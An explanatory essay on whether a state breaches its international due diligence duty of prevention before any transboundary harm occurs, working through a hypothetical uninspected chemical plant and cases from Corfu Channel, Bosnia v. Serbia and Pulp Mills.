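# Can a State Breach a Due Diligence Duty Before Any Transboundary Harm Occurs?

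## What is a due diligence duty, and why does it matter when it is breached?

In international law, due diligence is the reasonable care that a state must take to prevent, or reduce the risk of, harm from activities under its jurisdiction or control. States owe it to one another in many settings, from the protection of foreign embassies to the pollution of shared rivers. Its most developed application is the duty of prevention, which requires a state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states or to areas beyond national jurisdiction. This duty is a rule of customary law, which arises from the general practice of states rather than from a treaty. Lawyers agree on most of this, but less on when a careless state breaches the duty.

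Suppose a private company runs a chemical plant two kilometres from a border and stores enough toxic gas there to kill people in the neighbouring country. The host state's own law requires a safety inspection every year, but the regulator has never carried one out. Nothing has leaked. The neighbouring state learns about the missing inspections and wants them to start. Does it already have a legal complaint against the host state?

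If a breach requires transboundary harm, meaning significant harm in one state from an activity in another, the neighbour can ask and protest, but it cannot say that the host state has broken an obligation until a leak causes that harm. If the failure of care is itself the breach, the neighbour can demand the inspections as a matter of right before any leak. For most plants, the difference is one of timing and money. But if an activity's worst accident would be irreparable, as some people fear of advanced AI, a claim that arises only once the damage is done may come too late for anyone to bring it.

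### The state answers for its own omission

If the leak happens, the company will have caused it. International law does not normally treat a private firm's conduct as conduct of the state where the firm operates or, in legal terms, as "attributable" to that state. The host state answers instead for its own regulator's failure to inspect. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, accordingly separates responsibility for negligence from responsibility by attribution of private persons' conduct.

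This limits the state's burden. *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives the fullest statement of what that burden includes. It was written by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. A state need not involve itself in running a private plant, but it must set up an appropriate regulatory framework, apply it, and establish "suitable monitoring mechanisms", by which the Commission had inspection in mind. The host state in the example has met only part of this burden, because it has a statute but no inspectors at the plant.

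Switzerland accepted responsibility after chemicals from the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986. The International Law Commission recounts that the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. The admission is good evidence that a state is responsible for poor regulation of a private firm, but it is weak evidence on whether a breach can occur before any harm, because Switzerland made it after the pollution.

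Two sets of rules apply in such a case. Primary rules set out what a state must do, such as regulate hazardous plants with due diligence. Secondary rules determine whether a state that fails to do so has committed an internationally wrongful act (an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations), what it must then stop or repair, and who may complain. A Council of Europe report notes that the Commission completed its articles on state responsibility, the main text on the secondary rules, at the same 2001 session as the prevention articles. Harm could matter under either set of rules. A primary rule might forbid only causing harm, so a careless state that caused none would not have breached it. Or the secondary rules might make harm a condition of all responsibility, whatever the primary rule requires.

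It is still unsettled whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or a standard of conduct attached to another duty. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk by the lawyer who leads the Commission's current study of the subject, finds state practice that supports each view. She adds that failure to meet the standard still violates international law. Oyarzábal (2026), a fellow member of the Commission, thought it too early to decide whether due diligence belongs to the primary or secondary rules. In his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, he nevertheless observed that most states in the recent climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice tied due diligence to primary obligations. He also distinguished prevention, which he described as the rule, from due diligence, the standard for judging whether a state has complied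 with that rule.

### Effort and outcome

An obligation of conduct requires a state to make an effort, and the state can meet it even if the feared event occurs. An obligation of result is stricter because it requires an outcome, whatever the effort. The Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, gives an example. Fumes from a smelter in Canada had damaged land in the state of Washington, and the tribunal ordered the smelter to "refrain from causing any damage through fumes" there. Under an order like that, fumes that cause damage breach the obligation even if the smelter has good filters and conscientious inspectors.

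The duty of prevention is an obligation of conduct. The International Law Commission explains that a state does not guarantee that harm will never occur, but where it cannot prevent harm altogether, it must use its "best possible efforts" to minimise the risk. Pemmaraju (2023), the lawyer who steered the Commission's text to completion, concludes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that a state which has taken due care is not responsible for harm that happens anyway.

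So harm does not prove a breach, but it could still be necessary for one. A rule could consistently require both carelessness and harm for a breach, so that a careless state would not be in breach if no harm resulted. Whether the duty of prevention works this way depends on the legal sources, and calling it an "obligation of conduct" does not settle the question.

It helps to ask separately whether there was a risk, whether there was a breach, and whether there is harm to repair, since people often answer all three by looking only at whether an accident happened. The International Law Commission treats risk objectively, as the possible harm that a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen at the time. An explosion that no such observer could have foreseen does not show that the activity was risky in the legal sense, and a plant may carry a risk even though its owners sincerely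 think it safe. A state breaches its duty when it takes less care than the risk required. Harm is what a state repairs, for instance by paying compensation. In the border example, the risk is plain from the quantity of gas, the regulator's record falls well short of reasonable care, and nobody has been harmed. The open question is whether the absence of harm prevents a breach.

### From the *Alabama* to the Corfu Channel

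The duty is older than environmental law. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain, a neutral in the American Civil War, had let Confederate warships leave its ports. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A state therefore cannot excuse itself by pointing to its own weak laws. This would matter for the border plant if the host state had repealed its inspection law instead of ignoring it. In the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber gave the duty a general basis when he reasoned that sovereignty over a territory carries an obligation to protect the rights of other states there.

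The best-known formulation of the duty comes from the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the Corfu strait, in Albanian waters, along a channel that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another after taking her in tow. Britain told the Court that forty-four people had died; an unofficial summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives forty-five. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut twenty-two moored mines in the same channel.

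Nobody established who had laid the mines. Britain suspected two Yugoslav warships acting with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence too weak for so serious a charge. The remaining, narrower case was that Albania had known about the mines and kept silent. The Court refused to presume knowledge, or to shift the burden of proof, just because Albania controlled the waters. But because a victim can seldom investigate inside another state's borders, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, of which there was plenty. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and in May one of its batteries had fired towards British cruisers. The minelayers must have spent two hours or more in the waters off the coast, and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from shore. After a trial at the site on a moonless night, the Court's naval experts were sure that a normal lookout would have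 noticed the minelaying. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania failed to notify shipping of the minefield or warn the approaching squadron. The International Court of Justice based Albania's duties to do so on several principles. Lawyers still cite the case for one of them, that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other states' rights.

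A lookout post reported the ships at about one in the afternoon, and the Court considered what Albania's coastal authorities could have done between that report and the first explosion. On that account, Albania had done everything it did wrong before the first mine went off. One could reasonably infer that Albania would have been in breach even if the ships had missed every mine. But the judges did not have to decide this, because the two governments had asked them about responsibility for the explosions and the resulting damage and deaths. The case therefore suggests that the breach came before the harm, but does not settle the point.

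The word "knowingly" also raises a problem in the border plant example. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must have known of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state could actually have prevented or reduced it. A regulator that never inspects the plant could truthfully say it didn't know a valve was corroded. If the law always required actual knowledge, a state could use its own failure to inspect as an excuse.

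### The 2001 articles on prevention

The Commission's prevention articles largely remove that excuse. It is enough that the state should have known of the risk. The state must also take measures to identify risky activities on its territory, and must keep doing so for as long as the activities continue. The articles are not a treaty. The United Nations General Assembly took note of them, but they bind states only so far as they match customary law.

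Under Article 1, the articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission added the physical limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from policies such as a state's monetary policy. The harm must arise from a physical quality of the activity. The Commission gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. The risk that the explosives will go off by accident falls within the articles, but the possibility that somebody will fire the weapons does not, because that is not a consequence of storing them. A store of toxic gas easily meets this test, while harm that reaches the neighbouring state through another person's decision fits much less well.

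Under article 2, the risk in question includes a high probability of significant harm and also "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". "Significant" harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial. Because probability and magnitude are considered together, a very small chance of disaster may be covered even though an equally small chance of merely significant harm is not. The Commission put no figure on probability or magnitude, so a State can dispute whether a given plant poses such a risk, but it cannot argue that an accident is too unlikely to matter however bad it would be.

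Article 3 requires the state of origin, meaning the state with jurisdiction or control over the activity, to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at any event to minimise the risk. The phrase about best possible efforts comes from the International Law Commission's commentary, not from the article. Under the commentary, more dangerous activities require more care in designing the rules and more vigour in enforcing them, and what was once reasonable may stop being so as technology changes. The Commission expects more from a rich state with developed institutions than from a poor one, but it expects some vigilance and monitoring from every government. A state whose regulator has never visited a plant full of toxic gas would struggle to meet even that minimum.

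### Breach at the failure of care, or breach at the harm

The neighbour's options for responding were contentious throughout the drafting. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the work in its first years, proposed in the early 1980s that a failure to take the required preventive steps should not in itself "give rise to any right of action". His successor, Julio Barboza, dropped that sentence after criticism but, as Pemmaraju recounts, made clear that the affected state could seek redress only if the failure caused harm. Quentin-Baxter's proposal would have denied a state any claim based on the failure alone, even if the other state had flagrantly refused to take precautions. Barboza's condition, by contrast, concerned redress, and one can hold that a state has broken its obligation before any harm occurs even though its neighbour has nothing to redress yet.

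The final text contains neither restriction. The International Law Commission wrote in 2001 that a state likely to suffer harm may demand compliance with the duties of prevention even though the activity is lawful, and that "State responsibility could be engaged" if the state of origin does not fulfil them. The Commission did not make harm a condition there, but it said only that responsibility "could" be engaged, and it gave the potentially affected state no veto over the activity. The International Court of Justice has since addressed the question in its *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010 and its climate opinion of 2025.

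There are two answers to test. The first is that the host state is already in breach, because it owed its neighbour reasonable care and its regulator has taken none. A leak would add harm to repair, and perhaps a much larger claim, but the state would be in breach even without one. The second is that the missing inspections are bad government but not yet a breach, and that the host state will breach its duty only if and when the gas crosses the border.

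## Does the general law of state responsibility require harm?

If international law made harm a condition of all responsibility, the neighbour of the uninspected chemical plant could not complain of a breach before a leak, whatever the duty of prevention requires.

The general law of state responsibility does not require harm. Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the only conditions for an internationally wrongful act are attribution and breach. Damage matters under Article 31, which requires the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury it caused, whether material or moral. A state that breaches an obligation without causing harm has still committed a wrongful act, though it may owe little reparation.

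This was a change from the Commission's first approach. When it took up state responsibility in the 1950s, it worked on injuries to foreigners, where the question of responsibility arises only after someone has been harmed. In 1963 it turned to general rules on the consequences of breaking any obligation, developed mainly by the Italian jurist Roberto Ago. Pellet calls this the "Ago revolution" in *The ILC's Articles on State Responsibility for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. By 1980 the Commission had provisionally adopted a draft with the same two conditions, and it kept them through twenty more years of revision.

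The Commission explained in its commentary that whether a state's responsibility requires "damage", or some other element beyond disregard of an obligation, depends on the primary obligation. It wrote that "there is no general rule in this respect", although people sometimes claim that such an element is always required. If several states agree by treaty to enact the same law and one of them never does, that state has breached the treaty, and the others need not show that the missing law harmed them. Other obligations may work differently. The Commission wrote that whether a state is in breach as soon as it fails to act, or only when some further event follows, "cannot be determined in the abstract". The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints the commentary alongside the decisions that rely on it.

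In its draft commentary of July 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) likewise said that whether a breach requires fault, negligence or a lack of due diligence depends on the primary rule. It saw no difference in principle between acts and omissions, and observed that states have faced claims over omissions at least as often as over acts.

In *Biwater Gauff v. Tanzania* (2008), an investment tribunal had to decide whether a state can expropriate an investor that has suffered no economic loss. Relying on the Commission's commentary on damage, it held that the treaty did not require quantifiable loss, though an investor without loss might get only a declaration or an order instead of money.

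Article 2 therefore gives the neighbour only limited help. It refutes the claim that responsibility always requires harm, but it is consistent with the view that a breach of the duty of prevention in particular requires it.

### The *Rainbow Warrior* award

The usual example of responsibility without material damage is an arbitration between New Zealand and France. In July 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer on board. New Zealand caught and imprisoned two of them. Under an agreement of 9 July 1986, it handed them over to France, which undertook to keep them on Hao, a French island in the Pacific, for three years and not to let them leave without New Zealand's consent. France flew one of them to Paris in December 1987 and the other in May 1988, and neither returned to Hao.

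The two governments had already settled the damage from the sinking of the *Rainbow Warrior*. The arbitration concerned France's broken promise to keep its agents on Hao, and it is hard to identify anything New Zealand lost when they went home early. According to *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990), France objected that New Zealand had shown no damage of any kind, even moral, and that without damage there could be no duty of reparation. At the hearing, France accepted that damage can be moral or legal as well as material. The tribunal agreed, and found that France had caused New Zealand moral, political and legal damage by affronting the country's dignity. It declared France in breach and treated the public declaration as appropriate satisfaction.

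The Rainbow Warrior award is good authority that a state can be responsible without causing material loss. It is not quite authority that a state can be responsible without causing any damage, because the tribunal found that France had damaged New Zealand's dignity by breaking its word. But if that counts as damage, a requirement of damage will hardly ever exclude a claim, since any state, including the neighbour of the chemical plant, can feel affronted when another ignores an obligation owed to it.

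A more serious limitation of the award is that the tribunal did not have to decide what counts as breaching a duty to prevent harm. France had made a definite promise to keep two named people on an island, and the day it stopped doing so was clear.

### The case for requiring harm

A better argument for requiring harm starts from the primary rule, as Article 2 allows. The primary rule here is a duty of prevention, and the Commission adopted a special rule for such duties in Article 14(3). The breach of an obligation "requiring a State to prevent a given event occurs when the event occurs", and it lasts as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation. This rule is the source of the idea of an event-based obligation, which a state breaches only if the event it had to prevent takes place. On this view, the missing inspections will make the host state responsible if gas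 escapes, but without an escape the state has not breached its duty.

The Commission's commentary gives this argument some support. The Commission accepts there that duties to prevent are usually "best efforts obligations", so on the event-based reading a breach still requires both carelessness and the event. Its example, the obligation to prevent transboundary damage by air pollution in the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, is also close to the case at hand. According to the Commission, the breach of that obligation continued for as long as the pollution did.

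The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997 concerned a Czechoslovak scheme to divert the Danube. Czechoslovakia began works on its own territory in November 1991 and dammed the river in October 1992. The International Court of Justice dated the breach from the actual diversion. It treated the earlier works as preparation, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned them if it had reached an agreement with Hungary. Some national legal systems let a party to a contract sue early if the other party has definitively refused to perform. The Commission saw no equivalent in international law, apart from a rule on the repudiation of treaties. A defender of the event-based view can say that the host state is in the same position as Czechoslovakia before the damming, because it could still send an inspector and nothing has yet reached the neighbour.

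This last comparison is weaker than the rest because it is circular. Czechoslovakia's obligation concerned the river, so building on its own land did not yet breach it. But if the host state's obligation concerns inspection, failing to inspect is itself the breach, not preparation for one.

### From Ago's draft to Article 14(3)

The event-based idea is older than Article 14(3), and an earlier draft stated it more bluntly. Draft Article 23, which the Commission provisionally adopted in 1978 on Ago's proposal, covered obligations to prevent a given event by means of the state's own choosing. A state breached such an obligation only if the event happened and the state's conduct had failed to prevent it. Under a companion provision, draft Article 26, the breach occurred when the event began.

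If a state may choose how to prevent an event, whether through inspectors, insurance rules, licensing conditions or criminal penalties, its neighbour has no right to any particular measure. The neighbour has a right only to have the event prevented, so before the event happens it can't show that the state has failed.

This argument is serious, but it does not show that carelessness can never be proved before an accident. A state that may choose among several adequate measures still fails if it chooses none of them. The host state in the example passed a law requiring inspections and then ignored it, without choosing strict licensing instead. Free choice of means does make carelessness harder to prove before an accident, and perhaps impossible in borderline cases.

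The final articles of 2001 omitted draft Article 23, which expressly made the event a condition of breach, but kept the substance of draft Article 26, a provision on timing, in Article 14(3). The omission does not by itself show that the Commission rejected the idea behind draft Article 23, because the Commission was simplifying a whole group of drafts that sorted obligations by type. By 2001 it thought that the distinction between conduct and result could help to ascertain when a breach had occurred, but had no direct consequences for the articles themselves.

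### *Bosnia v. Serbia*

The International Court of Justice nevertheless treated the event as a condition of breach in its judgment of 26 February 2007 in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (*Bosnia v. Serbia*). The judgment is the best authority for the view that breach requires harm.

The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It did not attribute the killings to Serbia, so the remaining issue, as with the private chemical company, was whether the state had done enough about what others were doing. The Court held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had violated its obligation under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide.

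At first, the Court's account of that obligation seems to favour the neighbour. The Court described a duty of conduct, under which a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide. The standard is due diligence, and how much a state must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. The duty to act begins when the state knows, or should normally know, of a serious danger of genocide, even if genocide is not certain and no one has yet been killed. The Court thought any other starting point would be absurd for a duty to prevent.

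But in paragraph 431 the Court held that a state that failed to act when it could have can be responsible for breaching the duty only if someone commits genocide or one of the related acts listed in the Convention. The breach begins when that act begins. The Court cited Article 14(3), which it called a general rule of the law of state responsibility.

The Court therefore called the duty one of conduct and still required the event, so the neighbour needs a better argument than that label.

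Two features of the judgment also make it a weaker precedent for the view that a breach requires harm. First, the related acts in the Convention include conspiracy, incitement and attempt, so the "event" can come well before any killing. In the border example, that would be a little like treating a valve failure as the event even if the wind blew the gas away from the border. Second, the Court didn't require Serbia's omission to have caused the genocide. In its view, a state could be responsible even if it proved that its best efforts would have failed. Causation mattered only for compensation, which the Court refused because it could not conclude that Serbia would have averted the genocide by acting. It treated its declaration as sufficient satisfaction.

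This makes the event's role rather odd. Serbia's wrong was its failure to act, which the Court judged by what Serbia knew and could have done beforehand. That failure counted as a breach only because the genocide happened, even if action by Serbia would not have prevented it. If two governments did equally little about equal dangers and genocide followed in only one case, only that government would be in breach. There may be good reasons for a legal rule to work this way, such as sparing courts from judging failures that led to no harm, but it is hard to defend as an account of what the careless government did wrong.

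### How far the event-based rule reaches

There are three main replies to the case for requiring harm, and they are not equally good.

On one reading, Article 14(3) fixes only the *time* of a breach. The text gives this some support, since Article 14 deals with the "extension in time" of a breach. According to the United Nations collection, the Commission introduced paragraph 3 as a rule on the "temporal dimensions" of one category of breaches. The removal of draft Article 23 also supports this reading.

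The reply is not enough by itself. If an obligation is breached when an event occurs, and the event never occurs, the obligation is never breached. The timing rule therefore makes the event a condition of breach for any obligation within its scope, whether or not the Commission meant it to, and the Court read it that way in 2007. The reply works only as a point about scope. Article 14(3) governs obligations to prevent a given event, but it contains no test for deciding which obligations those are. The Commission wrote in the same commentary that the question of when a breach occurs, as opposed to being merely apprehended, "can only be answered by reference to the particular primary rule". So Article 14(3) cannot show that the duty of prevention is event-based. It determines the date of breach only after that has been shown on other grounds.

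Trail Smelter is weaker support for requiring harm than the Commission's use of it suggests. The tribunal's order imposed an obligation of result, so only damage could breach it. A duty to supervise a smelter with reasonable care is a different obligation.

Another reply is that the Court itself limited its reasoning. In paragraph 429 of the 2007 judgment, it observed that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one treaty to another. It said it did not intend to lay down a doctrine for every such duty and confined itself to the Genocide Convention, so the case cannot be cited as settling the law on pollution or dangerous technology. But this disclaimer is hard to reconcile with paragraph 431, where the Court relied on what it called a general rule. The fairest reading is probably that the rule in Article 14(3) is general, but that the Court decided only that it covers the duty to prevent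 genocide. That leaves open whether the rule also covers the duty to prevent transboundary harm, although a lawyer for the host state would have a respectable argument by analogy that it does.

The best reply is that a duty to supervise can be an obligation in its own right, and nothing in the Commission's articles rules this out. Article 12 defines breach as conduct "not in conformity with" what an obligation requires, and the Commission noted in its commentary that an obligation may require a state to provide facilities, take precautions or enforce a prohibition. Whether there is a breach depends on how what the state did compares with what it had to do. A state that had to take precautions and took none is therefore in breach, and Article 14(3) does not apply because the obligation was not to prevent an event.

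The Commission treated legislation in much the same way. No general rule determines whether a state breaches an obligation by passing an incompatible law or only by applying it. The answer again depends on what the obligation requires.

One objection is that any duty to prevent something can be redescribed as a duty to take care that it doesn't happen. If redescription were enough to avoid Article 14(3), the provision would never apply. *Bosnia v. Serbia* would also have been decided differently, because one could say that even before the first killing, Serbia had breached a separate duty to restrain the Bosnian Serb forces.

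The objection is right that a separate duty to supervise needs a legal source, such as a treaty clause or a customary rule that states accept as binding. Rewording the duty to prevent doesn't create one. But such sources exist. The treaty to enact a uniform law is a simple example. The 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations is closer to the present subject, since it requires a host government to take appropriate steps to protect foreign embassies. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for, among other things, the inaction of authorities who "failed to take appropriate steps". The case shows that a court can identify the steps a government owed and hold it responsible for not taking them, but the seizure had already happened, so the case doesn't show that Iran would have been in breach without it.

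### One missed inspection under three rules

An example with dates illustrates the practical difference. Suppose the chemical plant opens on 1 January 2020, and a treaty between the two states contains one of the three obligations set out below. No inspector ever visits. On 1 June 2023 a corroded valve fails, and gas drifts over the border and makes people ill until engineers seal the valve on 3 June. A proper inspection would have found the corrosion.

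Suppose first that the treaty obliges the host state only to use due diligence to prevent leaks that harm its neighbour, and that this obligation is event-based. The host state breaches it on 1 June 2023, and the breach ends when the gas stops on 3 June. The three years without inspections are strong evidence of carelessness, but the host state was not in breach during those years and would never have been in breach if the valve had held.

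If the treaty instead obliges the host state to inspect the plant once every calendar year, the duty is an obligation of conduct. The host state breaches it on 1 January 2021, the first day after a full year without an inspection, and on the most natural reading remains in breach until an inspector arrives. The breach does not require the leak, but the leak gives the neighbour an injury for which it can claim compensation.

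If the treaty contains both obligations, there are two breaches with two dates.

| What the treaty requires | Breach if the valve fails on 1 June 2023 | Breach if the valve never fails | Breach if inspectors do careful work every year and the valve fails anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence to prevent a harmful leak, as an event-based obligation | From 1 June 2023 | None | None |
| A yearly inspection | From 1 January 2021 | From 1 January 2021 | None |
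| Both | From 1 January 2021 for the inspections and from 1 June 2023 for the leak | From 1 January 2021, for the inspections only | None |

The dates are this precise only because the treaty sets an interval for inspections. The host state's own statute also requires a yearly inspection, but it could not supply these dates, because under Article 3 of the articles on state responsibility, a state that violates its own law does not commit an internationally wrongful act unless it also breaches an international obligation. If the treaty required only "reasonable supervision", a tribunal would have to decide when a reasonable government would have inspected a plant full of toxic gas. It might say within months of the opening, or it might allow a year or two. The breach would still come before the leak, but the neighbour would have more trouble proving when it began.

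The date of breach can decide whether the neighbour has a claim. Suppose the treaty expires on 31 December 2022, five months before the valve fails, and no customary rule replaces it. Under Article 13, a state cannot breach an obligation that does not bind it at the time. If the treaty contains only the event-based obligation, the neighbour has no claim under it, even though the host state missed all the inspections while the treaty was in force. If the treaty imposes a duty to inspect, the host state was in breach for two years, and the treaty's expiry does not erase that breach.

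The customary duty of prevention has no treaty clause that can be read in this way. Article 3 of the Commission's prevention articles looks most like the combined version, because it covers minimising risk as well as preventing harm, and a government can leave a risk far too high without any harm occurring. A lawyer for the host state would answer that minimising risk is only a means of preventing harm, so the article describes one event-based obligation. The wording allows both readings, so it matters how the International Court of Justice ruled when Argentina brought a case over a breach of such duties but could not prove any harm.

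## What did Pulp Mills decide about breach without harm?

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached procedural obligations under a treaty on the river it shares with Argentina. It found no breach of the treaty's substantive obligations, because Argentina could not prove that Uruguay had polluted the river. A procedural obligation requires a state to take a set step, such as assessing a risk, notifying a neighbour or consulting it. A substantive obligation concerns the protection itself, such as preventing pollution. The case is therefore good authority that a state can breach a procedural obligation without causing harm, but much less certain authority that it can breach a substantive one without causing harm.

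### Two mills on one river

The Statute of the River Uruguay is a treaty that Argentina and Uruguay signed on 26 February 1975 to achieve the "optimum and rational utilization" of the river that forms their border. It set up a joint commission, CARU, and a timetable for reviewing any planned works liable to affect navigation, the regime of the river or the quality of its water. The state planning the works must inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU thinks it might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify the other state and give it enough technical data to assess the probable impact. The other state has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either may go to the International Court of Justice.

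A plan that might cause damage triggers these duties, so a state can owe all of them before construction begins.

In July 2002 the promoters of a mill planned by the Spanish company ENCE approached the Uruguayan authorities about building near Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. CARU asked Uruguay for the environmental impact assessment in October 2002 and again in April 2003. It received a summary written for the public, found it inadequate and asked twice more. Uruguay gave the project its initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 without supplying the information CARU had requested. The Finnish company Botnia then proposed a second mill, Orion, a few kilometres downstream. Uruguay authorised it on 14 February 2005, again without giving CARU the information it had requested.

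In May 2005 the presidents of Argentina and Uruguay agreed to try to settle the dispute, and their foreign ministers set up a technical group with a 180-day deadline. While the group was meeting, which it did twelve times, Uruguay authorised a port for the Orion mill, the mill's chimney and concrete foundations, and ground clearing at the ENCE site. By 3 February 2006 both governments had declared the talks a failure, and on 4 May Argentina sued. The Court later refused both sides' requests for interim orders.

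ENCE suspended its work in March 2006, and on 21 September it announced that it would not build at the planned site. The map in the Court's judgment marks the mill as planned but not built. The Orion mill had been running for almost two and a half years when the Court gave judgment on 20 April 2010.

| | ENCE mill | Orion mill |
|---|---|---|
| Initial environmental authorisation | 9 October 2003 | 14 February 2005 |
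| Argentina received the impact assessment | 27 October and 7 November 2003 | Between August 2005 and January 2006 |
| Uruguay authorised ground clearing | 28 November 2005 | 12 April 2005 |
| Outcome | Company gave up the site on 21 September 2006 | In operation from 9 November 2007 |

### What Uruguay failed to do

The International Court of Justice found three procedural failures. The first was that Uruguay had not informed CARU before issuing the initial authorisations. Uruguay replied that CARU had known about both mills because the companies' representatives had told it. The Court held that information from the companies could not replace information from the state, since the treaty placed the duty on the state. A government therefore cannot meet a duty of this kind by relying on a private firm's disclosures.

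Uruguay had also notified Argentina too late. The Court considered that Argentina had to receive the impact assessment before Uruguay decided whether the project was environmentally viable, so that Argentina could help ensure the assessment was complete. Argentina received the ENCE assessment eighteen days after Uruguay authorised that mill, and the Orion file about six months after that mill's authorisation at the earliest. Uruguay had followed its own impact assessment laws, but the Court applied the rule that a state may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

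Uruguay's third failure was allowing construction to start during the negotiations. While the treaty's procedure was under way, Uruguay could neither build the mills nor authorise anyone to build them, because that would have left nothing to negotiate. Uruguay argued that foundations and ground clearing were only preliminary work, but the Court treated them as part of the construction.

Uruguay also argued that the two governments had agreed to bypass the treaty's procedure. In March 2004 their foreign ministers had reached an understanding that Uruguay would supply information on the ENCE mill and CARU would monitor the water. The Court accepted that two states may replace a treaty procedure by agreement, but found that Uruguay had never sent the information it promised. It also found that Argentina had not waived its rights by joining the technical group.

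The judges found the procedural breach by thirteen votes to one. Santiago Torres Bernárdez voted against. He was Uruguay's judge *ad hoc*, a temporary judge whom a state may appoint when none of its nationals sits on the bench.

Argentina also argued that Uruguay had to stop building until the Court ruled. The Court rejected this because the treaty gave neither Argentina nor the Court the final say over a project. Once the talks had failed, Uruguay could go ahead "at its own risk", so its wrongful conduct could not extend beyond 3 February 2006.

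That date matters to the question of harm because Uruguay committed the entire breach while neither site had a working mill. The breach ended three months before Argentina sued and twenty-one months before the Orion mill started up.

### The mill that nobody built

The ENCE mill is a very clear example of breach without harm, because no effluent from an ENCE mill ever entered the river from the ENCE site. The Court still held that Uruguay had failed to inform CARU about "each of the mills", and it relied on the dates of the ENCE notification when it found that Uruguay had notified Argentina too late. Someone who thinks that breach requires harm might argue that the Court was influenced by the Orion mill's eventual operation, but that would not explain its findings about the ENCE mill.

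In paragraph 78, the Court observed that the link between procedural and substantive obligations can be broken when a state breaches its procedural obligations and then abandons the project. In that case, the procedural breach remains even though no activity is left that could pollute.

*Pulp Mills* is a clearer precedent for breach without harm than the *Rainbow Warrior* award. The Court found that Uruguay had not performed an obligation and described this as an internationally wrongful act, without first looking for an affront to Argentina's dignity. This is how Article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility is meant to be applied.

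The precedent has limits, though. Uruguay had accepted a detailed treaty with deadlines, and most neighbouring states have nothing like it. Both governments also agreed that the mills were important enough that Uruguay had to inform CARU, so the judges did not have to decide how much risk triggers such a duty.

### The search for pollution

Argentina's main substantive claim rested on Article 41 of the treaty, in which each state agrees to protect the aquatic environment and prevent its pollution "by prescribing appropriate rules" and adopting appropriate measures. Argentina called this an obligation of result, while Uruguay called it an obligation of conduct but said the distinction mattered little because Uruguay had complied either way. The International Court of Justice held that it was an obligation to act with due diligence.

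Argentina argued that a precautionary reading of the treaty required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless, or at least both states to prove their case. The Court kept to its usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. It accepted that precaution may be relevant to interpreting the treaty and that a defendant should co-operate by producing evidence it holds, but held that neither point shifted the burden of proof. Argentina also complained that Uruguay had far better access to data on the mill's discharges. The Court was not persuaded, because Argentina had produced extensive data of its own and had access to Uruguay's.

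The Court had plenty of monitoring data. Argentine scientists sampled ten sites, Uruguay's environmental directorate sixteen, and Botnia four, while the state water company tested at the intake for the town's drinking water. The Court decided to weigh mainly the data and to give less attention to the experts' conflicting interpretations.

Some of Argentina's claims were weak by any standard. It alleged that dissolved oxygen had averaged 3.8 milligrams per litre, below CARU's minimum of 5.6. But the report it relied on used the Spanish word *oxidabilidad*, which Uruguay said meant the demand for oxygen, and Argentina's own study described the oxygen pattern as normal for the river. Its evidence on dioxins included one contaminated fish from a highly migratory species.

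Phosphorus was a more serious matter because it feeds algae and the river already had too much of it. Uruguay estimated that about 19,000 tonnes entered the river each year and that the mill contributed some 15 tonnes in 2008, less than a tenth of one per cent. Argentina did not dispute the figures. Uruguay's environmental directorate had warned in 2005 that the mill's nitrogen and phosphorus would roughly equal the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people, and had accepted the discharge on condition that Botnia, the company, compensated for it. In 2008 Botnia reached an agreement with the state water company on treating the town's sewage. The river still exceeded Uruguay's own limit for phosphorus, but the Court found no violation because the mill's share was so small, the level had already been high before the mill opened, and Uruguay was taking steps to compensate.

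An algal bloom occurred on 4 February 2009. Argentina blamed the mill, while Uruguay suggested that the algae had come from upstream and were most likely caused by extra sewage from the carnival crowds at Gualeguaychú. The Court held that Argentina had not shown that the mill's discharges caused the bloom, and it did not decide what the cause was.

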